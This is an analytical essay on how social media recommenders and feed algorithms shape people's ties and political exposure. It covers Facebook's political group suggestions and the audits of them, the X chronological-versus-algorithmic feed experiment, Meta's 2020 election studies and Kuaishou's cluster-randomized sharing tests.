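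Spending thirty minutes a week in a group shows engagement but is weak evidence that people find the group useful. A parent who spends half an hour arguing about vaccines counts the same as one who spends it getting advice on a newborn.

In 2017 and 2018, a Facebook task force called Common Ground studied how the company might reduce polarization. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that its data scientists found that some interest groups, often ones about hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. Other groups seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonize outsiders. One idea was to have the recommendation algorithms suggest a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across.

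The team warned that its proposals might reduce engagement and called some of them "antigrowth." Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, considered efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic," according to people familiar with his comments. Kaplan told the Journal that he had approved some changes and had been trying to bring rigour to the vetting of others. The team later disbanded. Rosen (2020), the company's vice president for integrity, replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the Journal had used a couple of rejected initiatives to suggest that Facebook didn't care, while ignoring dozens of changes and products that the research had informed.

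Horwitz and Seetharaman don't mention any test of the wider suggestions, and the result is hard to guess. A wider range might mean more hobby groups with a mixed membership, or political groups from the other side. Users would probably turn down most of the political groups, since people on Twitter were much less likely to follow back accounts from the opposing party.

### The halts of 2020 and 2021

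Facebook later stopped suggesting whole categories of groups. In September 2020, Tom Alison (2020), a vice president of engineering, announced in *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that the company would no longer suggest health groups, so that people would get health information from authoritative sources. Facebook had also stopped suggesting groups tied to the QAnon conspiracy movement or to US militias, and groups that repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers had rated false.

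Facebook did not announce its next change. At a Senate hearing in October 2020, Zuckerberg mentioned that the company had stopped suggesting groups for "all political content or social issue groups" ahead of the US election. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the measure was temporary and that Facebook was also filtering out all newly created groups. When senators asked about the 2016 presentation, Zuckerberg said he was "not familiar with that specific study." BuzzFeed News had a recording of a company meeting at which he had criticized the Journal's article about it.

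After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook made the temporary measure a lasting one. Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* that Facebook's own researchers had found American groups spreading fierce partisanship and even calls for violence after the election. On an earnings call in January, Zuckerberg said the company planned to keep civic and political groups out of its recommendations "for the long term" and to extend the policy worldwide (quoted by Poynter).

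The worldwide extension began in March, when Alison (2021) set out the rules in *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*. Facebook would also rank groups lower in its suggestions once they started to break its rules. It would not suggest new groups, whatever their topic, for their first 21 days, according to NDTV's *Facebook To Stop Recommending Political, Social Groups To Users Globally* (2021).

People could still search for political groups and invite friends to them, so some of those who would have joined through suggestions would still have joined in these ways. Invitations go to existing friends, who already tend to be similar, so halting the suggestions may have made joins to political groups rarer but the remaining ones more likely to connect similar people.

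### The Markup's audits

The Markup checked the halt with Citizen Browser, a project that paid a nationwide panel of Facebook users to share data from their feeds automatically. In December 2020, two months after Zuckerberg's testimony, The Markup found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook suggested most often to the project's more than 1,900 panelists were political. The top 100 included 25 political groups for Trump voters, 15 for Biden voters, and none for people who hadn't voted.

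In the published lists, all ten of the groups that Facebook suggested most often to Biden voters, on subjects such as cartoons, pets, cooking and old cars, also appear in the top 100 for Trump voters. No political group appears in both lists. An effective halt to political group suggestions would therefore have removed the suggestions that most clearly separated the two groups of voters and kept many that they shared. The lists don't show who joined the suggested groups. The panel was also tiny compared with Facebook's user base, and it was older, whiter and more liberal than the general population.

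Facebook told The Markup that it had a clear policy against suggesting such groups and would investigate. In a February 2021 letter to Senator Ed Markey, the company blamed technical issues in how it designated and filtered groups. A spokesman called the mistakes infrequent.

The Markup later published a fuller explanation, based on internal documents, in *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021). Facebook's filter classified a group by its content from the previous seven days, so a politician's fan club that spent a week sharing recipes could drop off the list of political groups and become eligible for suggestions again. Employees measured a "12% churn" in the list. In the data Facebook gathered on the problem, this turnover accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a suggestion for a political group. The company also updated the list in real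 time, while some suggestion systems refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours.

Suggestions for political groups had nearly vanished from the panel by the end of January, which gives a rough hint of how many joins the suggestions had caused. The Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club, a group devoted to President Trump's press secretary, had been gaining a net 440 members a day. After Facebook stopped suggesting it, the gain fell by roughly a third, to about 300. If 64% of the group's joins had come through suggestions, as in the extremist groups of 2016, that drop would mean that suggestions had caused about half of the joins attributed to them.

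That estimate is uncertain. Trump left office the day after the first period ended, which may have reduced interest in his press secretary. Growth also slowed in all 16 political groups that The Markup compared, including the Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Fan Club, where it fell by 40%. This suggests that Trump's departure wasn't the whole cause, but interest in politics may have declined after the inauguration. Net growth also depends on how many members leave, and more may have left in those weeks.

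A second audit, The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups*, covered February to June 2021. Just under a third of its 2,315 panelists had received at least one suggestion for a political group, but only one of the 100 most suggested groups was political, compared with 12 in December. Both audits found that suggestions for political groups had become much rarer. The figure of a third is consistent with this because it comes from searching all 460,000 suggested groups for the names of parties and politicians, which the first audit had not done.

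Facebook answered that even if all the groups were political, they made up only 0.2% of the groups it had suggested to the panel, and that more than three-quarters of them had reached only one person. Both sides' figures can be right, because 0.2% amounts to about 920 groups. If each had reached one panelist at random, about a third of the panel would have seen at least one. The Markup's keyword search also probably missed many political groups.

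### The rules since 2021

Alison's March 2021 post gave no end date for the halt. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would recommend more political content again, as part of a wider loosening of its content rules. It is unclear whether this brought political groups back into the suggestions.

Research on the group recommender itself is also scarce. The experiments that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 election changed people's feeds but not their group suggestions, so most public evidence about these suggestions still comes from leaked documents and The Markup's panel. Neither source shows how joining a group affects a person's later ties, but a 2026 study of students provides some evidence from offline groups.

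### How a shared group changes later ties

People who join the same group are usually already alike and might have become friends anyway. In *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by analyzing groups they had helped assign at random. In 2013, new students at the Technical University of Denmark joined social groups of about seven people. Each group met with an older student as mentor during the first semester and went on a weekend trip. The researchers separately randomized classrooms of about 30. Some students signed up late or changed groups, so the analysis uses the random assignment as an instrumental variable for the group each student joined.

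Participants carried phones that recorded their calls, texts and physical proximity to one another. The researchers counted two students as linked if their contact in the second semester was in the top 10% for pairs in their study programme. The groups' organized activities had ended by then. About 160 students had enough data for the analysis of social groups.

| | Pairs in different social groups | Pairs in the same social group |
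|---|---|---|
| Linked | 9% | 40% |
| Became Facebook friends | 21% | 90% |
| Meetings off campus per week | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Texts per week | 0.08 | 1.4 |

Sharing a classroom raised the chance of a link by only 3 percentage points, from 8%. A weak effect on each pair can still add up in a large group. At these rates, six groupmates would give a student about 1.9 extra links, and 29 classmates about 0.9. Most effects of the social groups shrank over time. The extra meetings had disappeared by the third semester, but the effect on phone calls lasted through the fourth.

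The social groups affected links between students almost entirely through triadic closure. Einsiedler and colleagues fitted a model in which a link can form directly between two students or as part of a triangle of three. Being in the same social group raised the chance that three students would form a triangle by about 11 percentage points, from close to zero. The estimated direct effect on pairs was slightly negative, but it was too imprecise to rule out a modest positive effect. In simulated networks, a simpler model that ignored triangles produced about the same number of links, 130 compared with 133, but only 10 triangles instead of 52. Similarly, a platform that counted only new ties would miss how tightly a group had clustered its members.

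The researchers also tested whether groups mainly connected students who were already alike. They compared pairs by sex, high school grades, parents' wealth and parents' education, counting two students as similar on the last three if both were above or both below the median for their programme. Sharing a group substantially raised the chance of a link for both similar and dissimilar pairs, and the difference between the two effects was never statistically significant. However, many of the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a large difference, so the effects may not have been equal.

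If they were equal, the mix of people in a group would determine the mix of new ties. A student with three similar and three dissimilar groupmates would gain about one extra link of each kind, while one with six similar groupmates would gain about two, both with similar people. This is induced homophily. A recommender could produce it by filling groups with similar people, or reduce homophily by suggesting mixed groups, which was the hope behind Common Ground's interest in hobby groups.

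Only joins caused by the suggestions would have this effect. In the example of 100 joins to extremist groups, the suggestions would change the later ties of the 38 people who would otherwise have stayed out. The other 26 who joined through a suggestion would have met the same members anyway. If the recommender uses people's memberships to choose further groups, each of the 38 could also affect the next round of suggestions. In 2020, the misinformation researcher Claire Wardle told BuzzFeed News about such "recommendation journeys" from groups protesting stay-at-home orders to groups opposing vaccines, though she was relying on anecdotes.

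The effect could be much larger or smaller on Facebook. The Danish students met in person, in groups of seven, when they were all looking for friends, whereas a Facebook group may have thousands of members who never meet. The students were also fairly homogeneous, and outside the groups only sex and grades were significantly associated with who became friends. Political allegiance matters far more to whom people accept online, so people in a politically mixed Facebook group might still connect mostly with their own side.

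## X's feed algorithm and whom people follow

A platform can also change people's ties through the posts it shows them, even without suggesting whom to follow. X, formerly Twitter, has a chronological feed called "Following", which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Its algorithmic feed, "For you", reorders those posts, hides some and adds posts from other accounts. Users can follow those accounts, so the algorithmic feed works partly as a people recommender.

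*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which the researchers, working without X's help, randomly assigned users to one of X's two feeds. They measured both whom users followed and what users thought, a comparison missing from the public evidence on Facebook's group suggestions.

### Recruitment and random assignment

The polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel. The researchers excluded 3,434 who used X less than several times a month. Of the 9,831 who remained, 6,043 agreed to take part and completed a first survey in July 2023. During the survey, the researchers assigned each person to a feed with equal probability. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed until a second survey about seven weeks later. 4,965 completed the second survey.

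The algorithmic feed is X's default, and 76% of participants had been using it. The other 24% had chosen the chronological feed. The assignment therefore produced four groups:

| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |
| Algorithmic | 1,841 | 1,918 |

The first row measures the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing people who moved to the algorithmic feed with similar people who stayed on the chronological one. The second row measures the effect of switching it off.

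About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their actual setting, 89% had complied. The main analysis compares people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it. If 15% of each arm used the other feed, 85% of one arm and 15% of the other used the algorithm, a gap of 70 points. The effect of actually using a feed would then be about 1.4 times the effect of assignment, although Gauthier and colleagues describe their estimates of the two as very similar.

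The researchers report dropout of about 22% in both arms, but the rate calculated from their participant counts is 18%. The higher figure may include people who received an assignment but never finished the first survey. Participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers calculated bounds on the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout did not drive the results.

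### Switching the algorithm on and off

The table gives the main effects in standard deviations. A shift of 0.14 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
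| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Following liberal accounts | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Only the four effects above 0.1 are statistically significant. Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

The study measured engagement with survey answers, not server logs. For example, 82% of people who switched the algorithm on said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. None of the main outcomes measured how useful people found their feed. The closest, life satisfaction, didn't change when people switched the algorithm on or off.

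Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The effect on attitudes came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Switching it off had no such effect. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, since three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed. The reported estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching off on conservative views, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal.

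The researchers collected lists of followed accounts for the 2,387 participants who shared their usernames, and a language model, Llama 3, classified the accounts. Of these participants, 556 had started on the chronological feed. Among them, the figure for conservative accounts was 8.0% for those who stayed on that feed and 11.7% for those who switched the algorithm on, a difference of 3.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0).

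These figures are probably the average share of a user's followed accounts that were conservative, although Gauthier and colleagues describe them as a higher chance of following any conservative account. Their chart labels the same outcomes as shares, and a yes-or-no outcome with this many people would have a wider interval, about −1.2 to 8.6. If so, someone who follows 100 accounts would follow about 12 conservative ones instead of 8.

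The extension also recorded what each person's chronological feed contained, whichever feed they used. This isolates the effect of new follows, because a chronological feed depends only on whom a person follows and what those accounts post. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't, a difference of 9 percentage points. There was no such difference before the experiment.

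The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger than 60%. Only 599 people ran the extension during the second survey. If they resembled the whole sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

### How a follow outlasts the feed

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off makes sense if the algorithm changes whom users follow and those follows remain after it is switched off. For example, a user might follow an activist after seeing one of their posts in the algorithmic feed. If the user later switches to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there until the user unfollows the activist.

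People who had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment had probably already made many such follows. Turning the algorithm off removed posts by strangers but did not remove anyone from their follow lists, and the types of account they followed did not change significantly. They did see more posts from news outlets, both liberal and conservative, because the algorithm had been demoting those posts. News outlets supplied 27% of posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones.

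No group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that new follows last is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, since X keeps followed accounts on a user's list by default. In simulations of Twitter's Who to Follow, the effects of recommending people to follow can also continue after the recommender is turned off.

One result fits this explanation less well. Among long-time users of the algorithmic feed, the figure for conservative accounts was about 10%, compared with 11.7% for people who had used it for only seven weeks. If the algorithm steadily added conservative accounts to people's lists, long-time users should have had more of them. The gap may be noise, the algorithm may have changed over the years, or the two groups may be different kinds of people.

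That last possibility is a more general problem for the explanation. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each row of the four-group table, but not between rows. People who had chosen the chronological feed were 1.5 years older on average and more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and to have a degree (63% against 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for news.

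Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics, and the results held, but they acknowledge that the groups may still differ in ways they didn't measure. For example, people who want more control over what they see may both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one. So the experiment provides good evidence that switching the algorithm on changed whom this group followed, but weaker evidence that lasting follows explain why switching it off had no effect.

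### What a removal test can miss

Companies often measure a feature's value by removing it for a random set of users. If the feature works by creating ties, the test will understate the effect it has had, because both groups keep the ties it created earlier.

For example, suppose a typical user has 400 contacts. A people recommender suggested 200 of them, and 80% of those are of the user's own type. The user found the other 200 without help, and 60% of those are of the user's own type. Overall, the share is 70%. If the user would have found 400 contacts at the 60% rate without the recommender, its true effect is to raise the share by 10 percentage points.

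Now suppose the company removes the recommender for one arm for a few weeks, and each user in both arms makes ten new contacts. Eight of the ten are of the user's own type with the recommender, and six without it. The same-type share of all contacts is then 70.2% with the recommender and 69.8% without it, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. The company could easily conclude that its recommender has almost no effect on who connects with whom.

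The gap among new contacts in this example is 20 points, so counting only the ties formed during the test would show the recommender's current effect. It wouldn't show how much of the existing network the recommender had shaped. The company could learn that by withholding the recommender from a random set of users when they sign up, before they have a history with it.

Removal tests do measure what would happen in the next few weeks if the company turned the feature off. On X, turning off the algorithmic feed had roughly no effect on whom people followed. A regulator that wanted to undo the algorithm's effect on people's networks would therefore probably need more than a chronological feed.

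The X experiment doesn't show how the algorithm affects new users either, because everyone in it already used X regularly, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People on the chronological feed may have used the algorithmic one before. If so, they would have kept some of the follows it had prompted, and the experiment would understate the algorithm's effect on people who had never seen it.

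### Homophily or a tilt to one side?

If the algorithm had increased political homophily, it would have shown more conservative posts to conservatives and more liberal posts to liberals. Instead, the share of political posts that were conservative rose for both sides:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |
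| Gap between the groups | 47.0 points | 44.9 points |

The two groups' feeds were slightly more alike under the algorithm, because the increase was larger for Democrats. Most of the difference between the feeds already existed in their chronological versions, and therefore in whom each group followed.

Other studies have also found a tilt to the right. In February 2023, Twitter's algorithmic feed showed right-leaning accounts more often, and left-leaning ones less often, than their follower counts would predict, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model operated each account with a fixed persona and chose whether to ignore a post, like it or follow its author. Compared with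 the chronological feed, the algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning personas, and suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning ones. With the 2024 algorithm, left-leaning users would see more from the other side and right-leaning users less, so the net effect on homophily is unclear.

The tilt could have arisen without X intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes content that attracts engagement, and that this content happened to be more conservative in this period. On average, posts in the algorithmic feeds had almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feeds.

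The algorithm handled activists' posts differently, promoting them more strongly to users on the activists' own side. This held for both Democrats and the combined group of Republicans and independents. The pattern is closer to homophily, since it gives people more chances to come across activists who already agree with them.

Whether the new follows increased homophily depends on who made them, and the main estimates for follows combine all participants. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and conservative accounts make up 14% of the accounts Republicans follow and 2% of those Democrats follow. The average is 8%, as it was among X users who stayed on the chronological feed. An average rise of 3.7 points could come about in several ways:

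| Who follows more conservative accounts | Republicans' share | Democrats' share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting point) | 14% | 2% | 12 points |
| Only Republicans | 21.4% | 2% | 19.4 points |
| Both equally | 17.7% | 5.7% | 12 points |
| Only Democrats | 14% | 9.4% | 4.6 points |

The first of these changes would be a large increase in homophily and the last a large decrease. It seems more likely that Republicans and independents made most of the new follows, since their attitudes shifted and those of Democrats mostly didn't. If so, a feed with a similar tilt for everyone increased homophily because the two sides responded to it differently. Testing this would require comparing follows by party, but the researchers say their sample is too small to test reliably for differences between groups.

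### Meta's 2020 experiments

Before the X study, the largest experiments on feed algorithms had found no effect on political attitudes. Meta ran them with outside academics during the 2020 US election, on Facebook and Instagram users who had consented. Both experiments described here lasted from September 24 to December 23, 2020.

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random group. The control group, which kept the algorithm, spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US monthly user, while the chronological group spent 37% more, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the control group. On Facebook, the chronological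 feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content.

In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) kept the algorithm but made it rank all posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower. An internal Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics, and a group or Page was classed as like-minded or not based on the average estimate for its members or followers.

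The two experiments changed the mix of content differently. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the shares for the chronological feed:

| Share of Facebook content from | Usual algorithm | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
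| Sources on neither side | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |
| Like-minded, among sources with a side | 72% | 72% | 56% |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows that the chronological feed reduced content from political sources on both sides proportionally, so it did not make the feed more balanced. Much of the like-minded content therefore probably came from the friends, Pages and groups people had chosen, not from the ranking. Nyhan and colleagues' change did alter the balance, but participants engaged with the like-minded posts they saw at a higher rate than the control group did, which offset part of the reduction.

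Neither experiment had a significant effect on affective polarization or most other attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main outcomes. Cunningham (2023) estimates the margin of error for affective polarization at about 0.03.

These results resemble those from switching the algorithm off on X. Facebook's participants had also been using an algorithmic feed, and the experiments left their friends, Pages and groups in place. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, which helps to explain why Meta's studies found no effect on political attitudes. This would explain why views on policy changed when the algorithm was switched on at X but not in Meta's experiments. Affective polarization doesn't need this explanation, because it did not change on X even when the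 researchers switched the algorithm on.

Nyhan and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warned that the effects of the two changes might not be symmetrical. They also called for experiments on new users. Among their own participants, the effects did not vary with how long someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against a large role for accumulated history. But the analysis was exploratory, and even a person who had joined only a year earlier would already have had many friends and groups.

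Cunningham gives other reasons why small effects in these experiments are compatible with large ones in society. The experiments measured attitudes after about six weeks, changed one person's feed but not their friends' feeds, and took place after Facebook had cut partisan content. Cunningham roughly guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times as large as the experiments would measure. That would be enough to matter, although Cunningham doubts that social media has been the main cause of polarization in the US, partly because polarization began growing long before social media existed.

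Friends are a source of interference here. Some of the posts in a participant's chronological feed came from people who still had the algorithmic feed, which had already influenced what they wrote and shared.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated all users switching to a chronological feed at once. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what users see and how they respond. They measured segregation by whether these prominent accounts fell into clusters with separate audiences. The simulated switch reduced segregation in every month and modestly reduced engagement.

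This is some evidence that an experiment on individuals can miss a change in the network. However, the model assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet in the previous month, so simulated users can shift their attention among familiar accounts but cannot discover new ones. This is an important gap because X's algorithm seems to have had its lasting effect by leading users to new accounts. The model also matched real segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 across months.

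### Changes to the algorithm during a study

The control group in Guess and colleagues' experiment may not have seen Facebook's usual feed. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, meant to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made these changes during the experiment and that the published paper did not report them. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on November 3, 2020.

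The original study found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the temporary changes cut this content by 24% throughout the experiment, and only in the algorithmic feed, then Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. The true figure is probably between 22% and 41%, since the drop began almost halfway through the experiment. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the election may also have changed how much misinformation people posted.

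Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". That caveat covers the criticism in principle, but it omits that the control group's ranking changed partway through, which affects what the comparison means. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, Meta has cited the study as evidence that its platforms have less influence on politics than many people assume.

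The criticism matters less for whose content people see. Nyhan and colleagues report that the share of content from like-minded sources in their control group stayed stable throughout the experiment, including the weeks after the election. The temporary changes therefore seem to have had little effect on that share, even if they affected misinformation.

X could also have changed its algorithm during the 2023 experiment without telling anyone, so independence from the platform would not have prevented this problem. But because the experiment was independent, X had no say in its questions or design. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who was assigned to evaluate the Meta collaboration, called that arrangement "independence by permission." He judged the research rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda, as Iyer reports.

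Because they worked independently of X, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used, and on volunteers to share their feeds and usernames. Meta, by contrast, could apply its changes directly and record what every participant saw. Independent researchers have since gone beyond comparing a platform's existing feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on consenting users, four of them designed to reduce polarization.

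The political scientist Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, raises a problem for both kinds of study. Platforms change so quickly that findings about them go out of date, and nobody can repeat the original experiment. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed after the 2020 study, under pressure from TikTok. The X results describe the summer of 2023, about a year before the platform's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, so the finding that X's algorithm favoured conservative accounts may go out of date quickly. The finding that follows persist should hold for longer, because it depends on the list of accounts a user follows, which has changed less.

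## Kuaishou's sharing experiment: randomizing clusters of users

The experiments at LinkedIn, Meta and X all randomized individual users, so users in one arm could affect users in the other. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, tried to limit this interference by giving whole clusters of connected users the same version of a feature. It also tested the feature by randomizing individual users at the same time, and the two designs produced very different results.

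### A worked example of interference

Suppose a platform gives a people recommender to a random half of its users, and each of them starts d extra ties, choosing partners evenly from both arms. Because only half the users start these ties, each user in either arm receives an average of d/2 of them.

| | Extra ties started | Extra ties received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the recommender | d | 0.5d | 1.5d |
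| Users without it | 0 | 0.5d | 0.5d |
| Difference between the arms | d | 0 | d |
| Launch effect (everyone has it) | d | d | 2d |

The test measures only half of the launch effect, whatever share of users have the recommender. If that share is p, people in both arms receive pd extra ties from others, so the difference between the arms is still d. This is why the earlier LinkedIn example, with a tenth of members treated, also gave half.

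Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose the extra invitations go to popular people who accept only a fixed number. Treated users might then gain d ties each while control users lose d each. The measured difference would be 2d, even though launching to everyone would create no extra ties.

When interference makes the arms more alike, it also makes a real effect harder to detect. In *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference*, Wilson and Uminsky (2017) model this by assuming that some users in effect receive the other version through their contacts. If 20% of users do, the expected difference between the arms is 60% of the true effect, and the test needs about 2.8 times as many users for the same chance of detecting it.

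### Randomizing whole clusters

Cluster randomization tries to keep people who affect each other in the same arm. It takes four steps:

1. Build a graph that links users who interact, with stronger links for those who interact more.
2. Divide the graph into clusters so that as much of the link weight as possible falls inside them.
3. Assign each cluster at random, so that everyone in it gets the same version.
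4. Compare the average outcome per user in the treated and control clusters, counting clusters instead of users as the independent units when calculating the uncertainty.

In the worked example, suppose a share s of the extra ties stay inside the user's own cluster and the rest go evenly to both arms. Treated users then receive most of the extra ties, and the difference between the arms becomes (1 + s)d. If every extra tie stays inside its cluster, s is 1 and the test measures the full 2d.

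In real networks, many links run between clusters. When LinkedIn divided its network into 10,000 balanced clusters, members had on average only about 20% of their connections in their own cluster (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019, *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*). In a Facebook test, clusters contained about 40% of the links (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Network experimentation at scale*). In the example, these figures would give estimates of 1.2d and 1.4d, which are still well below 2d but closer to it than the ordinary test's d. Dean Eckles, Brian Karrer and Johan Ugander had argued in earlier work that a user surrounded by treated contacts is in a situation closer to the one after a launch, even if a few of the contacts are untreated.

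Randomizing clusters also reduces precision. People in the same cluster tend to behave alike, so a thousand users from one cluster provide less information than a thousand picked at random. In the Facebook test, the confidence interval for one outcome was about four times as wide under cluster randomization, though the two parts of the test may have differed in size. Larger clusters contain more links but leave fewer units to randomize. If every cluster had one user, the test would be an ordinary A/B test, and if one cluster held all users, there would be no other group to compare it with.

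Natural communities differ greatly in size, and some experimenters force clusters to be equal to gain precision. Karrer and colleagues compared equal and uneven clusters on a graph of about 2 billion users and 90 billion links. After they adjusted for users' behavior before the experiment, tests with either kind of cluster could detect effects of about the same size, and a much larger share of links fell within the uneven clusters. Estimates can become unreliable, though, when a few giant clusters hold a substantial share of all users.

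### How Kuaishou built its clusters

Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe Kuaishou's method in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*. They tested a set of changes meant to get people to share more, such as a new video ranking and a new order for the contacts in the sharing panel. The panel resembles a people recommender because it suggests whom to send a video to, although it presumably draws on people the user already knows.

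To build the graph, they combined five kinds of relationship that correlated with sharing, and gave each pair of users a weighted total. They then modified a common clustering method called Louvain. It starts with every user in a separate cluster and repeatedly moves users to the neighbouring cluster that offers the largest gain:

gain = user's link weight to the cluster − link weight expected by chance

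The chance term is larger for active users and for clusters with many links. Once no move helps, the method treats each cluster as a single point and repeats the process. Left alone, it tends to produce a few enormous clusters. Kuaishou's version, Balanced Louvain, subtracts a penalty from the gain once a cluster exceeds half the maximum allowed size:

penalty = 0.3 × average user's total link weight × (cluster size − half the maximum) / half the maximum

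Clusters could have at most 250,000 users. If the average user's link weight is 20, a cluster of 200,000 has a penalty of 3.6. Suppose a user would gain 12 from joining that cluster and 9 from joining a small one. The penalty reduces the 12 to 8.4, so the user joins the small cluster. At the end, the method splits any cluster that is still too large by moving out the members with the weakest links to the rest.

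The method grouped about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, with an average of 5,045 users each. About 44.7% of shares were between users in the same cluster, which would give an estimate of 1.45d in the worked example.

A separate test on 550,000 users in one city shows how the size limit reduces the share of links kept inside clusters. Ordinary Louvain kept 54.8% and balanced Louvain 51.1%, but ordinary Louvain's largest cluster held a fifth of the users, about three times as many as balanced Louvain's. Min and colleagues conclude that their method is better, using a score they devised. Half of the score's weight goes to even cluster sizes and a guaranteed size limit, so it was likely to favour a method built for both. The score doesn't measure how precise an experiment on these clusters would be, and uneven clusters did well on that measure at Facebook. However, Facebook's researchers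 also warned about outliers like a cluster with a fifth of all users.

### The same feature under two designs

Kuaishou ran the two experiments at the same time on 2% of its users, with different people in each. The results below are the treatment group's gains over its control group.

| Outcome | User randomization | Cluster randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| Users who shared at least once | +5.0% | +14.8% |
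| Users who sent at least one message | +1.9% | +5.0% |
| Retention after seven days | +0.05% | +0.13% |
| Within-group share ratio | 49.7% | 90.4% |

The last row shows how well each design contained the sharing, measured as the fraction of shares to people in either group that went to someone in the sender's own group. Under user randomization with two equal groups, about half of these shares should stay within the group, as they did here.

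The 90.4% ratio leaves out shares sent to people in neither arm, so it overstates how well the clusters contained sharing. With only 2% of users in the experiment, most shares that left a cluster probably went to these people. They had the old version, so they did not send treated users the extra shares they would send after a launch. The 44.7% of shares that stayed inside clusters is therefore a better guide to how closely the test resembled a launch.

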